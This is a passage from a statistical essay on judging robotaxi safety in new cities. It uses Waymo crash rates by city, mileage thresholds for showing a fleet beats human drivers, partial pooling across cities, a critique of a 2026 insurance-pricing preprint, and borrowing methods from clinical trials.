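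Successive releases of Waymo's data also allow a comparison over time. The first pair of columns below uses the figures to December 2025, and the second shows the June 2026 figures minus those. Waymo changed its definition of an injury crash in October 2024, and federal reporting rules changed in June 2025, both before the earliest of these releases.

| City | Crashes, miles to December 2025 | Rate | Crashes, miles January–June 2026 | Rate |
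|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 40 in 68.6 million | 0.58 | 12 in 23.5 million | 0.51 |
| San Francisco | 41 in 53.5 million | 0.77 | 14 in 28.9 million | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 34 in 37.9 million | 0.90 | 24 in 29.2 million | 0.82 |
| Austin | 7 in 10.7 million | 0.65 | 4 in 10.3 million | 0.39 |

The rate fell in all four cities in the table. It also fell in Atlanta, from 0.93 through March 2026 to 0.62 over the next three months, based on five crashes and then two. The combined rate for the four cities fell from 0.71 to 0.59, a drop that chance could easily produce with counts this small. Even if the drop is real, better software would explain it just as well as new cities starting badly and then improving, because Phoenix, the oldest market, also improved.

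The mix of streets Waymo drives in San Francisco also changed in early 2026, when the company joined its Bay Area service areas together and expanded service at airports (Waymo, 2026). The human benchmark for San Francisco fell from 7.47 to 6.71 over the half-year, which implies a benchmark of about 5.3 for the newly driven miles. Waymo's crash rate on those miles would then be about 0.09 times the benchmark, compared with 0.10 before. So as the service spread to streets where people crash less, this ratio held steady while Waymo's own crash rate fell. The opposite happened between Phoenix and San Francisco. I would not put much weight on 14 crashes, but expanding within a city and launching in a new one may call for different methods.

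### What agreement between five cities can prove

Waymo presented its June 2026 figures as evidence of consistency because its results had not changed even though its operating environment had changed a good deal. In the same announcement, Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said that consistency across locations supports the strength of the conclusions. The consistency is good evidence that these cars crash less than human drivers in these cities, because the benchmarks come from four states' crash records, and all of them would have to be badly wrong in the same direction for the claim to be false. It is weaker evidence that the cars would crash less than human drivers in a sixth city.

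Waymo chose the five cities. If it opens where its own tests predict good results, the cities' records agree partly because of that choice. In that case, the records apply best to the next city Waymo would pick for itself, and less well to one that it has postponed or that a government has invited it to enter. The comparison also leaves out the newest markets, where problems with adapting to a new place would be most likely to appear.

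All five cities also depend on one company's release process, so a fault in the shared software would affect them all at once. When Waymo stopped its freeway rides, it stopped them in every market that had them. None of the five cities gets appreciable snow, so their combined records provide no more evidence about driving in snow than one city's records would.

Differences in software versions could distort the comparison between cities. Based on EVMagz's mileage for June 2025, about half of Phoenix's miles came in the following year, compared with 64% of San Francisco's, 75% of Los Angeles's and 85% of Austin's. If newer releases drive better, cities with more recent miles look better partly for that reason. Comparing only the first half of 2026, when the cities presumably ran similar releases, largely removes this problem. San Francisco (0.48) is then close to Phoenix (0.51), as in the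 full record, and Los Angeles (0.82) is still well above both, so software versions probably don't explain Los Angeles's higher figure.

Teoh and colleagues interpret their results as showing that Waymo maintained its level of safety as its technology developed and its ODD grew, but they caution that the results may not apply to places Waymo expands to in the future or to other companies.

### Cruise on the same streets

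Some evidence supports the warning about other companies. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. Chen and Shladover compared both fleets' crashes from March 2022 to August 2023 with those of Uber's human drivers in the same city, excluding freeways. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per million miles than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. They warn that they had too little data to conclude that either system was safer or less safe than people. Their Uber figures also date from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when traffic may have been quite different.

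Cruise, by contrast, had claimed 65% fewer collisions over its first million miles than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Its benchmark came from a University of Michigan study, which estimated that those drivers crashed once every 15,414 miles. Chen and Shladover object that the study may have counted some crashes twice, and that it applied a higher crash rate to the whole city than the one it reported with the most confidence. The same fleet could therefore look much safer or more dangerous than human drivers, depending on the benchmark. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

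Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate, but they did compare the types of crashes. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's 41 police-reportable driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's 64. Teoh and colleagues judged that the robotaxi was, or may have been, the main contributor in 9 of Cruise's crashes (22%) and 10 of Waymo's (16%), a gap too small to mean much with so few crashes. Driving location explains part of the difference in crash types, since 88% of Cruise's crashes but only 48% of Waymo's happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less.

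Five of the 41 Cruise crashes were in Austin. If officials there had taken Waymo's Phoenix record as evidence about driverless taxis in general, they would have applied it to Cruise, which had different software, a different approval process, and possibly a worse record on the one set of streets where both companies operated.

Officials outside California couldn't have made Chen and Shladover's comparison. California's utility regulator requires companies carrying passengers in driverless cars to report their miles every quarter. Axios and IIHS both note that Waymo is the only large operator nationally that volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles every month by location, separating driverless from supervised driving. They found 10 police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but nobody outside the company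 can calculate a crash rate for any city from those.

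## How many miles a new city needs on its own record

If a city judges a driverless fleet only by its local record, the number of miles the fleet must drive to show that it crashes less often than human drivers depends mainly on how severe a crash must be to count.

### With no crashes at all

The simplest case is a fleet with a clean record. Under the Poisson model, a fleet whose true rate equals the human benchmark b would still have no crashes in m million miles with probability e^(−bm). For 95% confidence that the fleet is better than the benchmark, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

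m = −ln(0.05) / b ≈ 3 / b

The fleet therefore has to drive without a crash until human drivers would, on average, have had three.

| Crashes counted | Human benchmark per million miles | Clean miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury, Austin | 3.25 | 0.9 |
| Serious injury, San Francisco | 0.39 | 7.7 |
| Serious injury, Atlanta | 0.22 | 13.6 |
| Serious injury, Austin | 0.17 | 17.6 |
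| Serious injury, Phoenix | 0.10 | 30 |
| Fatal, four areas combined | 0.022 | 136 |

The injury benchmarks come from Waymo. The fatal crash rate comes from Teoh and colleagues, who counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on surface streets.

A fleet needs the most miles where human drivers crash least. In Phoenix, it needs almost four times as many miles without a serious injury as in San Francisco. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, found that a fleet in Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles because fatal crashes there are so rare.

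Waymo's serious-injury figures show which of its cities have reached the threshold on their own records. The last column gives the chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had so few crashes.

| City | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 32.1 | 2 | under 0.001% |
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Phoenix | 9.2 | 1 | 0.1% |
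| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 2.8% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Atlanta's 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash are too few to show that the fleet's rate of such crashes is lower than that of human drivers. About one in seven fleets with the human rate would also have no serious-injury crashes over that distance. The record does rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate more than 1.6 times the human one.

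Austin passes the test above, which puts the whole 5% on one side, but it narrowly fails if 2.5% is left at each end, as in Waymo's published intervals. By that convention, a fleet with no serious-injury crashes needs 21.7 million miles in Austin, and Waymo has driven 21.1 million. Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time. If one Austin crash turned out to be serious, the 2.8% would become 13%, and Austin would fail both tests.

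### When crashes happen

Each crash the fleet has increases the distance it must drive. With one crash, it must drive far enough that human drivers would have had 4.7 crashes. With two, human drivers would have had 6.3, and with three, 7.8. For serious injuries in Atlanta, the required distance is 13.6 million miles with no crashes, 21.6 million with one, 28.6 million with two and 35.2 million with three.

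These distances are enough only to show that the fleet is better than the benchmark, and measuring how much better takes more miles. Estimating a crash rate to within 20% either way, with 95% confidence, takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 crashes, whatever the rate is. Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin is 0.52 per million miles, so 96 crashes would take about 185 million miles there. A fleet that crashed half as often would need twice that distance.

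Even a good fleet can easily fail the test through bad luck if it drives only the minimum, enough miles to expect three serious crashes at the human rate. If its true rate of serious crashes in Atlanta were a fifth of the human rate, it would still have a 45% chance of losing its clean record to at least one serious crash over 13.6 million miles. A city that wants a fair test should therefore also ask about power, the probability that a fleet that really is better will pass. The usual target is 80%.

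The required distance is the shortest at which, for some number of crashes the city might allow, a fleet with the human crash rate would stay within that number at most 5% of the time and the better fleet would do so at least 80% of the time. The second column below gives that distance as the number of crashes human drivers would have had over it.

| Fleet's true rate, as a share of the human rate | Human crashes over the distance | Any injury, Austin (million miles) | Serious injury, Atlanta (million miles) | Fatal, four areas (million miles) |
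|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 14 | 136 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 1.5 | 22 | 215 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 1.9 | 29 | 286 |
| 50% | 19.4 | 6.0 | 88 | 882 |
| 80% | 141 | 43 | 640 | 6,400 |

For any one kind of crash, the required distance also depends heavily on how much safer the fleet is than human drivers. A fleet that crashes at 80% of the human rate needs about 47 times as many miles as one at 5%. Across all five cities, Waymo's serious-injury rate is 5% of the benchmark, so 14 million miles would probably be enough in Atlanta if the same held there. But a city that plans its test around that 5% is relying on evidence from elsewhere. If it doesn't want to rely on that evidence, it has to choose a figure itself, and choosing 50% makes the test six times as long.

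### The billion-mile argument

The best-known version of these calculations is in *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, and 8.8 billion miles to measure its rate to within 20%. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any Kalra and Paddock knew of, would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles if it drove day and night at an average of 25 mph. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

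At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo has now driven 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel, just short of the 275 million. It added about 92 million miles in just four cities in the first half of 2026, roughly eight times the pace of the imaginary fleet.

The assumed improvement matters even more. For a fleet with an 80% lower death rate, the 11 billion miles fall to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock's power formula would give 177 million, which is too low, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The formula uses a normal approximation, which they recommend only when more than about 30 events are likely, and a much safer fleet would have only a few.

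Changing the benchmark roughly halves the required distance again, to the 286 million miles in the table. Kalra and Paddock used the rate of deaths per mile on all roads, whereas the figure from Teoh and colleagues is the rate of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile on city surface streets, which is about twice as high.

At the injury rate in Paddock's own paper, 0.77 per million miles, about 8 million miles would usually be enough to show that a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes was better than human drivers. Automotive Fleet reported her warning in 2016 that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That warning was too broad, but it was right for deaths and for fleets only slightly better than human drivers.

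Young objected more generally, arguing that fleets in California, the United States and China needed "only" millions of miles to validate a fatal-crash target. Young criticized RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the Gaussian distribution in their estimates, which ranged from 5 billion to 30 billion miles. That criticism doesn't apply to RAND's 275-million-mile estimate, which uses the binomial distribution. Young's "millions" is also broad enough to include that figure.

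A single new city can't soon build up enough miles to assess fatal crashes. Waymo drove 3.2 million miles in Atlanta between March and June 2026. At that pace, it would need about ten more years to reach 136 million miles, even with no fatal crash. Over the miles Waymo has driven in its five cities together, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes at the rate Teoh and colleagues found. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately because it says it has too few miles for a significant result. Its count of crashes with serious injuries or worse, which includes deaths, is three. The fleet would pass against the human benchmark only if at most one of those three crashes was fatal.

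### Repeated looks, updates and shared faults

The formulas above apply to a single test planned in advance. But Waymo publishes new figures every few months, and a city can check them each time. Suppose it checks at the first four distances where a pass becomes possible: no crashes when human drivers would be expected to have 3.0, one at 4.7, two at 6.3 and three at 7.8. Each check alone has a 5% chance of passing a fleet that is no better than human drivers. The chance that such a fleet passes at least one of the four is about 11%, and it keeps rising with more checks.

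Restarting the count after each crash is worse. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers will eventually drive any given distance without a crash by chance. On average, the fleet needs 19 / b million miles to complete a crash-free run of 3 / b million miles. In Atlanta, it would drive about 86 million miles and have about 19 serious crashes before its operator could report 13.6 million miles without one.

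*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of a zero-crash test. A failure ends the test, and the tester may not simply extend it. Depending on how severe the failure was, the developer must change the system and begin a new test. Restarting the count then makes sense because the system has changed. But by the same reasoning, an operator that regularly updates its software would have to keep restarting the count. If each release lasted three months, none would get more than a few million miles in Atlanta, far short of 13.6 million.

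Pooling miles from several releases avoids this problem only by assuming that the crash rate stayed the same. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that software updates and changing environments can break that assumption, but still consider it a useful approximation. A pooled record would mislead most if a release made the system worse after many good miles. The benchmark can also change. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because cars improved.

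Faults shared by the whole fleet make a clean record weaker evidence, even if the software never changes. Suppose each fault causes three serious crashes on the same day. If the overall crash rate is unchanged, these incidents happen a third as often as single crashes would, so the fleet needs three times as many clean miles for the same strength of evidence. For Austin, the 3.6 expected crashes would become 1.2 expected incidents, and the chance of a clean record at the human crash rate would rise from 2.8% to 30%. The three Waymos that drove into one construction zone are a mild example of a shared fault.

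The frequency of some shared causes doesn't depend on mileage. A fleet of 1,000 cars accumulates miles ten times as fast as a fleet of 100, but both go through the same number of ice storms and power cuts in a year. A company that expands quickly in a new city can therefore meet the mileage target before its cars have driven through a full year of the city's weather.

### Do minor crashes predict serious ones?

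When there are too few serious crashes to measure safety, the usual remedy is to count something more frequent. Bishop (2016) argued for this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a system-safety mailing list soon after the RAND study came out. Driverless cars keep their seat belts and airbags, he argued, so the number of crashes matters more than the number of deaths, and 100 cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars must also drive under the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

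In Atlanta, Waymo had seven injury crashes, compared with about 56 expected at the human rate. Even allowing for chance, its true injury crash rate is unlikely to be above 1.5 per million miles. At that rate, about one in seven of its injury crashes would have to be serious for Waymo to match the human rate of 0.22 serious crashes per million miles. For human drivers in Atlanta, the share is about one in 29, or one in 20 without Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo could therefore match the human serious-crash rate only if its injury crashes were about three times as likely to be serious as those of human drivers.

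The data from the other cities suggest the opposite. Across all five, about 5.7% of human drivers' injury crashes are serious, which would predict about 10 serious crashes among Waymo's 183 injury crashes, but there were three. Airbag crashes lead to the same forecast. Both measures therefore overestimated the danger, probably because so many of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. This is reassuring about Atlanta's surface streets, but it also shows that the link between minor and serious crashes depends on who is driving and where. A freeway service could have few injury crashes but a larger share of serious ones among them.

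The most frequent collisions are the least useful for comparing Waymo with human drivers. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reported changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo says nobody can yet estimate the comparable human figure with much certainty.

Near misses have a similar problem, since none of the human benchmarks in the previous sections covers them. A city would also need to know how often a near miss turns into a crash. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this can depend on the ADS, because an ADS influences the situations it gets into. Disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the ADS, are easier to count, but Zhao and colleagues report that forecasts from Waymo's disengagements up to 2019 varied with the statistical model.

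Waymo had two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, 92% below the human rate, which implies about one claim per million miles for human drivers. A new city would then need about 3 million miles without a claim, more than it needs for injury crashes, because injury claims are rarer. Claims also depend on who was liable, so they can miss a crash in which someone else hit the robotaxi and was badly hurt. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to the same mailing list, warns against baselines that use only paid claims. It also argues that a good average can hide a harmful concentration of risk, for example when an ADS shifts danger from one group of road users to another.

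For evidence on deaths, Waymo cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations require no new miles of driving, but the crashes all happened on one suburb's roads.

### Recent attempts to cut the miles

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests for automated braking and driving, in a study funded by the car-parts maker Continental. They rated each method on its mathematics, assumptions and readiness for use. They found gaps or serious weaknesses in all ten and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

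Part of the reduction in required miles comes from accepting less certainty. According to the review, ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned, uses 67% confidence in its example. At that level, Atlanta would need only 5 million clean miles, and Waymo would already have passed. Betschinske and colleagues consider lowering the confidence level a major threat to validity unless the tester has a good reason for it.

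The choice of prior can have a similar effect in a Bayesian test, which combines a prior belief about the crash rate with the data. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives the familiar requirement of 3 / b. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice that analysts usually regard as neutral, gives more weight to rates near zero and lowers the requirement to 1.9 / b. For serious injuries in Atlanta that is 8.7 million miles, and Waymo has driven 8.6 million. The same clean record therefore clearly fails with the flat prior and nearly passes with the Jeffreys prior, though neither prior is based on data from Atlanta. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for adding outside knowledge, such as results from other cities.

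Sequential tests are a sounder way to reduce the miles needed, because they allow for repeated checks of the data from the start. The best known, Abraham Wald's, compares two possible rates after every mile and stops when the data strongly favour one of them. Suppose a city wants to distinguish the human rate from a rate 80% lower, with a 5% risk of passing a bad fleet and a 20% risk of failing a good one. For serious injuries in Atlanta, the fleet would pass after about 16 million miles with no serious-injury crashes, and each such crash would add 9 million. The fixed test in the power table needs 29 million miles however well the fleet does. Wald's minimum of 16 million is still longer than 13.6 million, and Betschinske and colleagues agree that the main gain is being able to check the data at any time. They also criticize an earlier proposal for car safety that compared an acceptable rate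 with a worse one, because a system worse than acceptable could then pass too often.

Another approach calculates the failure rate as the frequency of a trigger, such as an object in the road, multiplied by the chance that the system fails when it meets one. Testers can estimate the two separately, and 97.5% confidence in each gives at least 95% confidence in the result. Tests on selected scenarios can supply the chance of failure. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes such tests as the dominant response to Kalra and Paddock.

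This approach is attractive for a new city because anyone can count triggers there before a driverless car arrives. The chance of failure at each trigger usually has to come from another place or an older version of the system, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for adjusting it when the system changes. If local drivers or roads make the same trigger harder to handle, the estimate will be too low, and counting more triggers won't fix it.

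## Pooling crash records across cities

Waymo had 7 injury crashes in its first 8.6 million driverless miles in Atlanta, or 0.81 per million. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.68. In the other four cities with published figures, it had 176 injury crashes in 262.7 million miles, or 0.67 per million. Using only Atlanta's miles ignores 97% of the evidence about these cars, but combining all the miles assumes that Atlanta is no different from Phoenix. Partial pooling uses the other cities' records without that assumption.

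### How much a city's own record counts

Statisticians call a separate estimate for each city "no pooling" and a single estimate for all of them "complete pooling". Under partial pooling, the analyst assumes that each city has its own true rate and that these rates come from one common distribution, then uses the records to estimate how wide that distribution is. A simple version builds on the Poisson model:

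N ~ Poisson(λE)

log λ = β + α, with α ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Here N is a city's crash count, E its miles in millions and λ its true rate. β sets the typical rate, and α is the city's departure from it. Logarithms keep the rates above zero and make the departures proportional, so τ = 0.2 means that cities typically lie within about 20% of the typical rate. If τ is zero, every city has the same rate, which is complete pooling. If τ is very large, each city's estimate depends almost entirely on its own record.

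The resulting estimate is close to a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average of the cities, where Z = w / (w + K)

Actuaries call Z = w / (w + K) the credibility weight, where w is the city's mileage in millions and K is the mileage at which its own record gets half the weight. Suppose the average crash rate per million miles is μ and the true rates vary between cities with variance v. Chance gives the city's observed rate a variance of μ/w. The best weight on the city's own record is then v / (v + μ/w), which equals w / (w + K) with K = μ/v. If cities differ a lot, K is small and the city's own record soon gets most of the weight.

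In the four cities other than Atlanta, Waymo's injury crash rates range from 0.52 to 0.86. Chance would produce about half of the variation between them, and the rest implies a between-city variance of 0.01085, or a standard deviation of 0.10. K is then 0.67 / 0.01085, or about 62 million miles. Atlanta's own rate of 0.81 gets a weight of 8.6 / (8.6 + 62) = 0.12, so its pooled estimate is 0.12 × 0.81 + 0.88 × 0.67 = 0.69. Pooling narrows the 95% interval from 0.33–1.68 to 0.51–0.90.

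That narrow interval is calculated as if the standard deviation were known to be 0.10, but four cities are too few to estimate it precisely. A 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from zero to about 0.56.

| Standard deviation between cities | K (million miles) | Atlanta's weight Z | Atlanta's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | unlimited | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 62 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
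| 0.30 | 7.4 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.56 | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited (no pooling) | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |

The choice has little effect on Atlanta's estimate because Atlanta's rate is close to the average, but it would matter much more for a city whose rate is far from the average.

American road agencies already use this kind of weighting to find dangerous stretches of road. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* gives the example of a mile of rural road that had 12 crashes in a year, when 4 would be predicted from similar roads. The standard formula puts a weight of 0.56 on the prediction, which gives an estimate of 7.5. The paper also found that partial pooling across road classes predicted Ohio's crashes much better than complete pooling. A state has many thousands of road segments from which to estimate how much roads differ, but Waymo has published comparisons for only five cities.

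### Jang's model of four cities

An insurer must quote a price before a fleet has driven a mile in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tackles that problem with a larger version of the model:

log λ = β₀ + xβ + α(city) + γ(software version) + δ(city and version)

The x terms describe a city's driving conditions: the share of main roads, the density of intersections, the share of intersections with traffic signals, and the amount of driving in rain, in fog and at night. The γ term lets a new software release change the crash rate everywhere, and δ lets a release do unusually well or badly in one city.

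Jang fitted the model to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The last two columns below come from the simpler credibility formula, which Jang used as a check before fitting the full model.

| City | Reported crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight Z | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
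| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. Austin's own rate is the highest, but its estimate is almost the same as those for San Francisco and Los Angeles because the overall average of 5.59 has 88% of the weight.

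The paper is a single-author preprint with rough data. It counts every reported crash, however minor, so its average crash rate is about eight times Waymo's injury crash rate. Jang warns that the paper's average is also more than ten times the rate of liability claims, which are what an insurer would pay.

Jang's mileage estimates are a bigger problem. Jang interpolated the total between Waymo's published milestones and divided it among the cities by their shares of all miles driven to December 2025. But Phoenix's share has been shrinking. In the first half of 2026, Phoenix had 26% of the four cities' miles, not the 40% Jang assigns it, and Austin had 11%, not 6%. With Waymo's later city totals and EVMagz's figures for June 2025, the same crashes come to roughly 4 per million miles in Phoenix, 5 in Los Angeles, 6 in Austin and 7 in San Francisco. The highest rate is then less than twice the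 lowest, instead of 3.5 times.

The weights of 0.12 to 0.46 also depend on how one measures noise. Jang estimated it from how much crash rates varied within a city between quarters and software versions, which was far more than chance would produce. Another formula in the same paper allows only for chance variation and sets K at 1/τ² crashes. With the paper's estimate of 0.38 for τ, the spread between cities, K is about 7 crashes and the four weights would be between 0.91 and 0.97. Austin's own record therefore counts for 12% or 91%, depending on whether the extra variation within cities is real. Some of that variation may come from the mileage figures, because the public data don't give mileage for each software update.

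### Which cities borrow from which

The simple model uses crash records from all the other cities equally to make estimates for a new one. Jang wanted estimates for Boston to rely more on San Francisco's records than on Phoenix's, and used machine learning to measure how similar cities are.

The method divides seven cities into 5,239 small map cells and collects public data on each cell's roads, population, commuting, land use and fatal crashes. A small neural network converts these features into 32 numbers per cell, and is trained to give similar numbers to cells where human drivers crash about equally often. Jang then averages these numbers across each city and converts the distance between two cities' averages into a similarity score of at most 1. The model assumes that similar cities have similar α values, so it estimates a new city's α as a weighted average of existing cities' values,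 with more uncertainty when the match is worse.

Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, and Miami and San Francisco score 0.80. Denver's closest matches are Austin at 0.76 and Phoenix at 0.74. These scores are relative, because Jang set the scale so that the median pair of cities scores 0.5.

Training on human crash rates is a weakness, because those rates predicted Waymo's own crash rates poorly in most of its later cities. Two cities with the same risk for human drivers could pose different risks for an ADS, and Jang acknowledges that the scores may miss hazards specific to an ADS, such as construction zones.

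The estimated α values for the four cities range from −0.02 to 0.09, each with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Since all four are close to zero, weighting them differently hardly changes the forecast for a new city.

### Forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver

| City | Most similar city | Median forecast (crashes per million miles) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
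| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

All three medians are far below the lowest rate in the four existing cities, 2.90, and Denver's interval excludes the observed rates of three of those cities. The estimates seem to be low because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the software-version term. About 99% of the crashes involved a single version, whose estimated effect multiplies the crash rate by about 6. Including that effect would raise the medians to about 4.2 for Miami, 7.2 for Boston and 6.0 for Denver, in line with the existing cities.

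The same problem affects Jang's example of updating a forecast after a city's first million miles. Denver's estimate falls from 0.98 to 0.65 with no crashes and rises to 1.76 with three. Jang presents three crashes as a bad outcome, but five or six would be normal at the average rate of the existing cities. The updating works correctly, but the initial estimate is too low.

### Testing the forecasts on known cities

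Jang also tested the models by leaving out one city at a time, fitting each model to the other three, and forecasting the left-out city's crash count. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual count, so scores closer to zero are better.

| City left out | One rate for all cities | Independent city effects | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −17.0 | −6.6 | −7.0 |
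| Phoenix | −86.9 | −5.8 | −6.0 |
| Los Angeles | −13.4 | −7.6 | −7.4 |
| Austin | −15.9 | −8.2 | −9.8 |
| Total | −133.2 | −28.2 | −30.2 |

Partial pooling performs much better than a single rate for all cities. The single-rate model is complete pooling, although the paper's abstract calls it "no pooling". No pooling couldn't be compared because it gives no forecast for a city without data. Phoenix accounts for about two-thirds of the single-rate model's total, and is probably the city whose mileage Jang overestimated most.

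The best-scoring forecasts are also vague. Their average score of about −7 is the same as that of a forecast that spreads probability evenly over about 1,100 possible crash counts. Partial pooling scored best mainly because it allowed for more uncertainty, which is useful for an insurer but doesn't give a precise crash rate for a new city.

The learned similarity did slightly worse than treating the cities as unrelated draws from one distribution. Jang calls the partial-pooling models a tie, because their order changed when the random simulations were rerun, and argues that four cities are too few to tell them apart. To find out how many would be enough, Jang simulated extra cities, each with 40 crashes, whose crash rates followed the learned similarity. With about twelve cities, the test favoured the learned similarity over a simpler measure based on raw features 80% of the time.

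That calculation assumes the similarity measure is correct and shows how soon the data would confirm it. Waymo already operates in more than twelve cities, so researchers could test whether the measure is correct if the company published mileage for all of them.

### How medicine discounts earlier trials

Medical statisticians have worked on the same question for longer, because new trials often resemble old ones without matching them exactly. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed discounting the old data through their likelihood, which measures how well each possible parameter value explains them. The analyst raises this likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 before combining it with the new data. The old trial is ignored at a₀ = 0 and counts in full at a₀ = 1.

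For event rates, this amounts to multiplying both the old events and the old exposure by a₀, as *An Adaptive Information Borrowing Platform Design for Testing Drug Candidates of COVID-19* shows. With a₀ = 0.1, the other four cities' record would count as 17.6 crashes in 26.3 million miles. Adding Atlanta's record gives 24.6 crashes in 34.9 million miles, or 0.71 per million miles. The credibility estimate of 0.69 corresponds to a₀ of about 0.24, because K is 24% of the other cities' mileage.

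The discount applied to earlier data can change the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen analysed an AIDS drug trial with 183 patients, using an earlier trial with 823. The 95% interval for the drug's effect included zero when the earlier trial had a weight, a₀, of 0.26 or less, but not when the weight was 0.53. They allow the data to help choose a₀, but the analyst still has to give it a prior, and they recommend reporting results for several choices.

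Meta-analytic priors begin with a partial-pooling model of several earlier trials and use its forecast for the next trial as the prior. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, dealt with the danger that the new trial contradicts the old ones. They mixed the forecast with a vague prior:

prior = w × vague prior + (1 − w) × forecast from earlier trials

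According to *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, w corresponds to the probability that the old and new evidence conflict. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* sets it at 50% in an example for a rare brain disease. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* describes software that handles Poisson data, so the method also works for crash counts.

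Suppose a new city starts with w, the weight on the forecast from Waymo's other cities, at 50%. That forecast counts as about 41 injury crashes in 62 million miles, and the vague prior counts as one crash in 1.5 million miles. After 5 million local miles with 4 injury crashes, w rises to 69% and the city's estimate is 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. With 10 crashes, w falls to 13% and the estimate is 1.57. Without the vague prior, the estimate would be only 0.77, even though the city's own rate was 2.0. The vague prior gives this protection only after local crashes have happened, and before the first mile the weights are the ones the analyst chose.

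Other methods, such as the one in *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors*, link the discount to how comparable the outside patients are. This resembles Jang's use of city similarity. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* reports that 2026 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration covers power priors, mixture priors and hierarchical models.

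Favorable data from another city can make a fleet more likely to pass a safety test even if it is no better than human drivers in the new city. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials are typically not possible when requiring strict type I error control* gives an example from drug trials. Good results in adults make a drug look better in children whatever happens in the children's trial, so both effective and ineffective drugs are more likely to pass. If a city allows a fleet no better than human drivers at most a 5% chance of passing, without assuming anything about the new city, evidence from Phoenix will not normally shorten the test.

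### Are the cities exchangeable?

All of these methods assume some form of exchangeability, meaning that once the model accounts for measured differences, the analyst has no reason to expect one city's rate to be higher than another's and could swap the cities' names without changing the model. This assumption must hold for the new city as well as the old ones.

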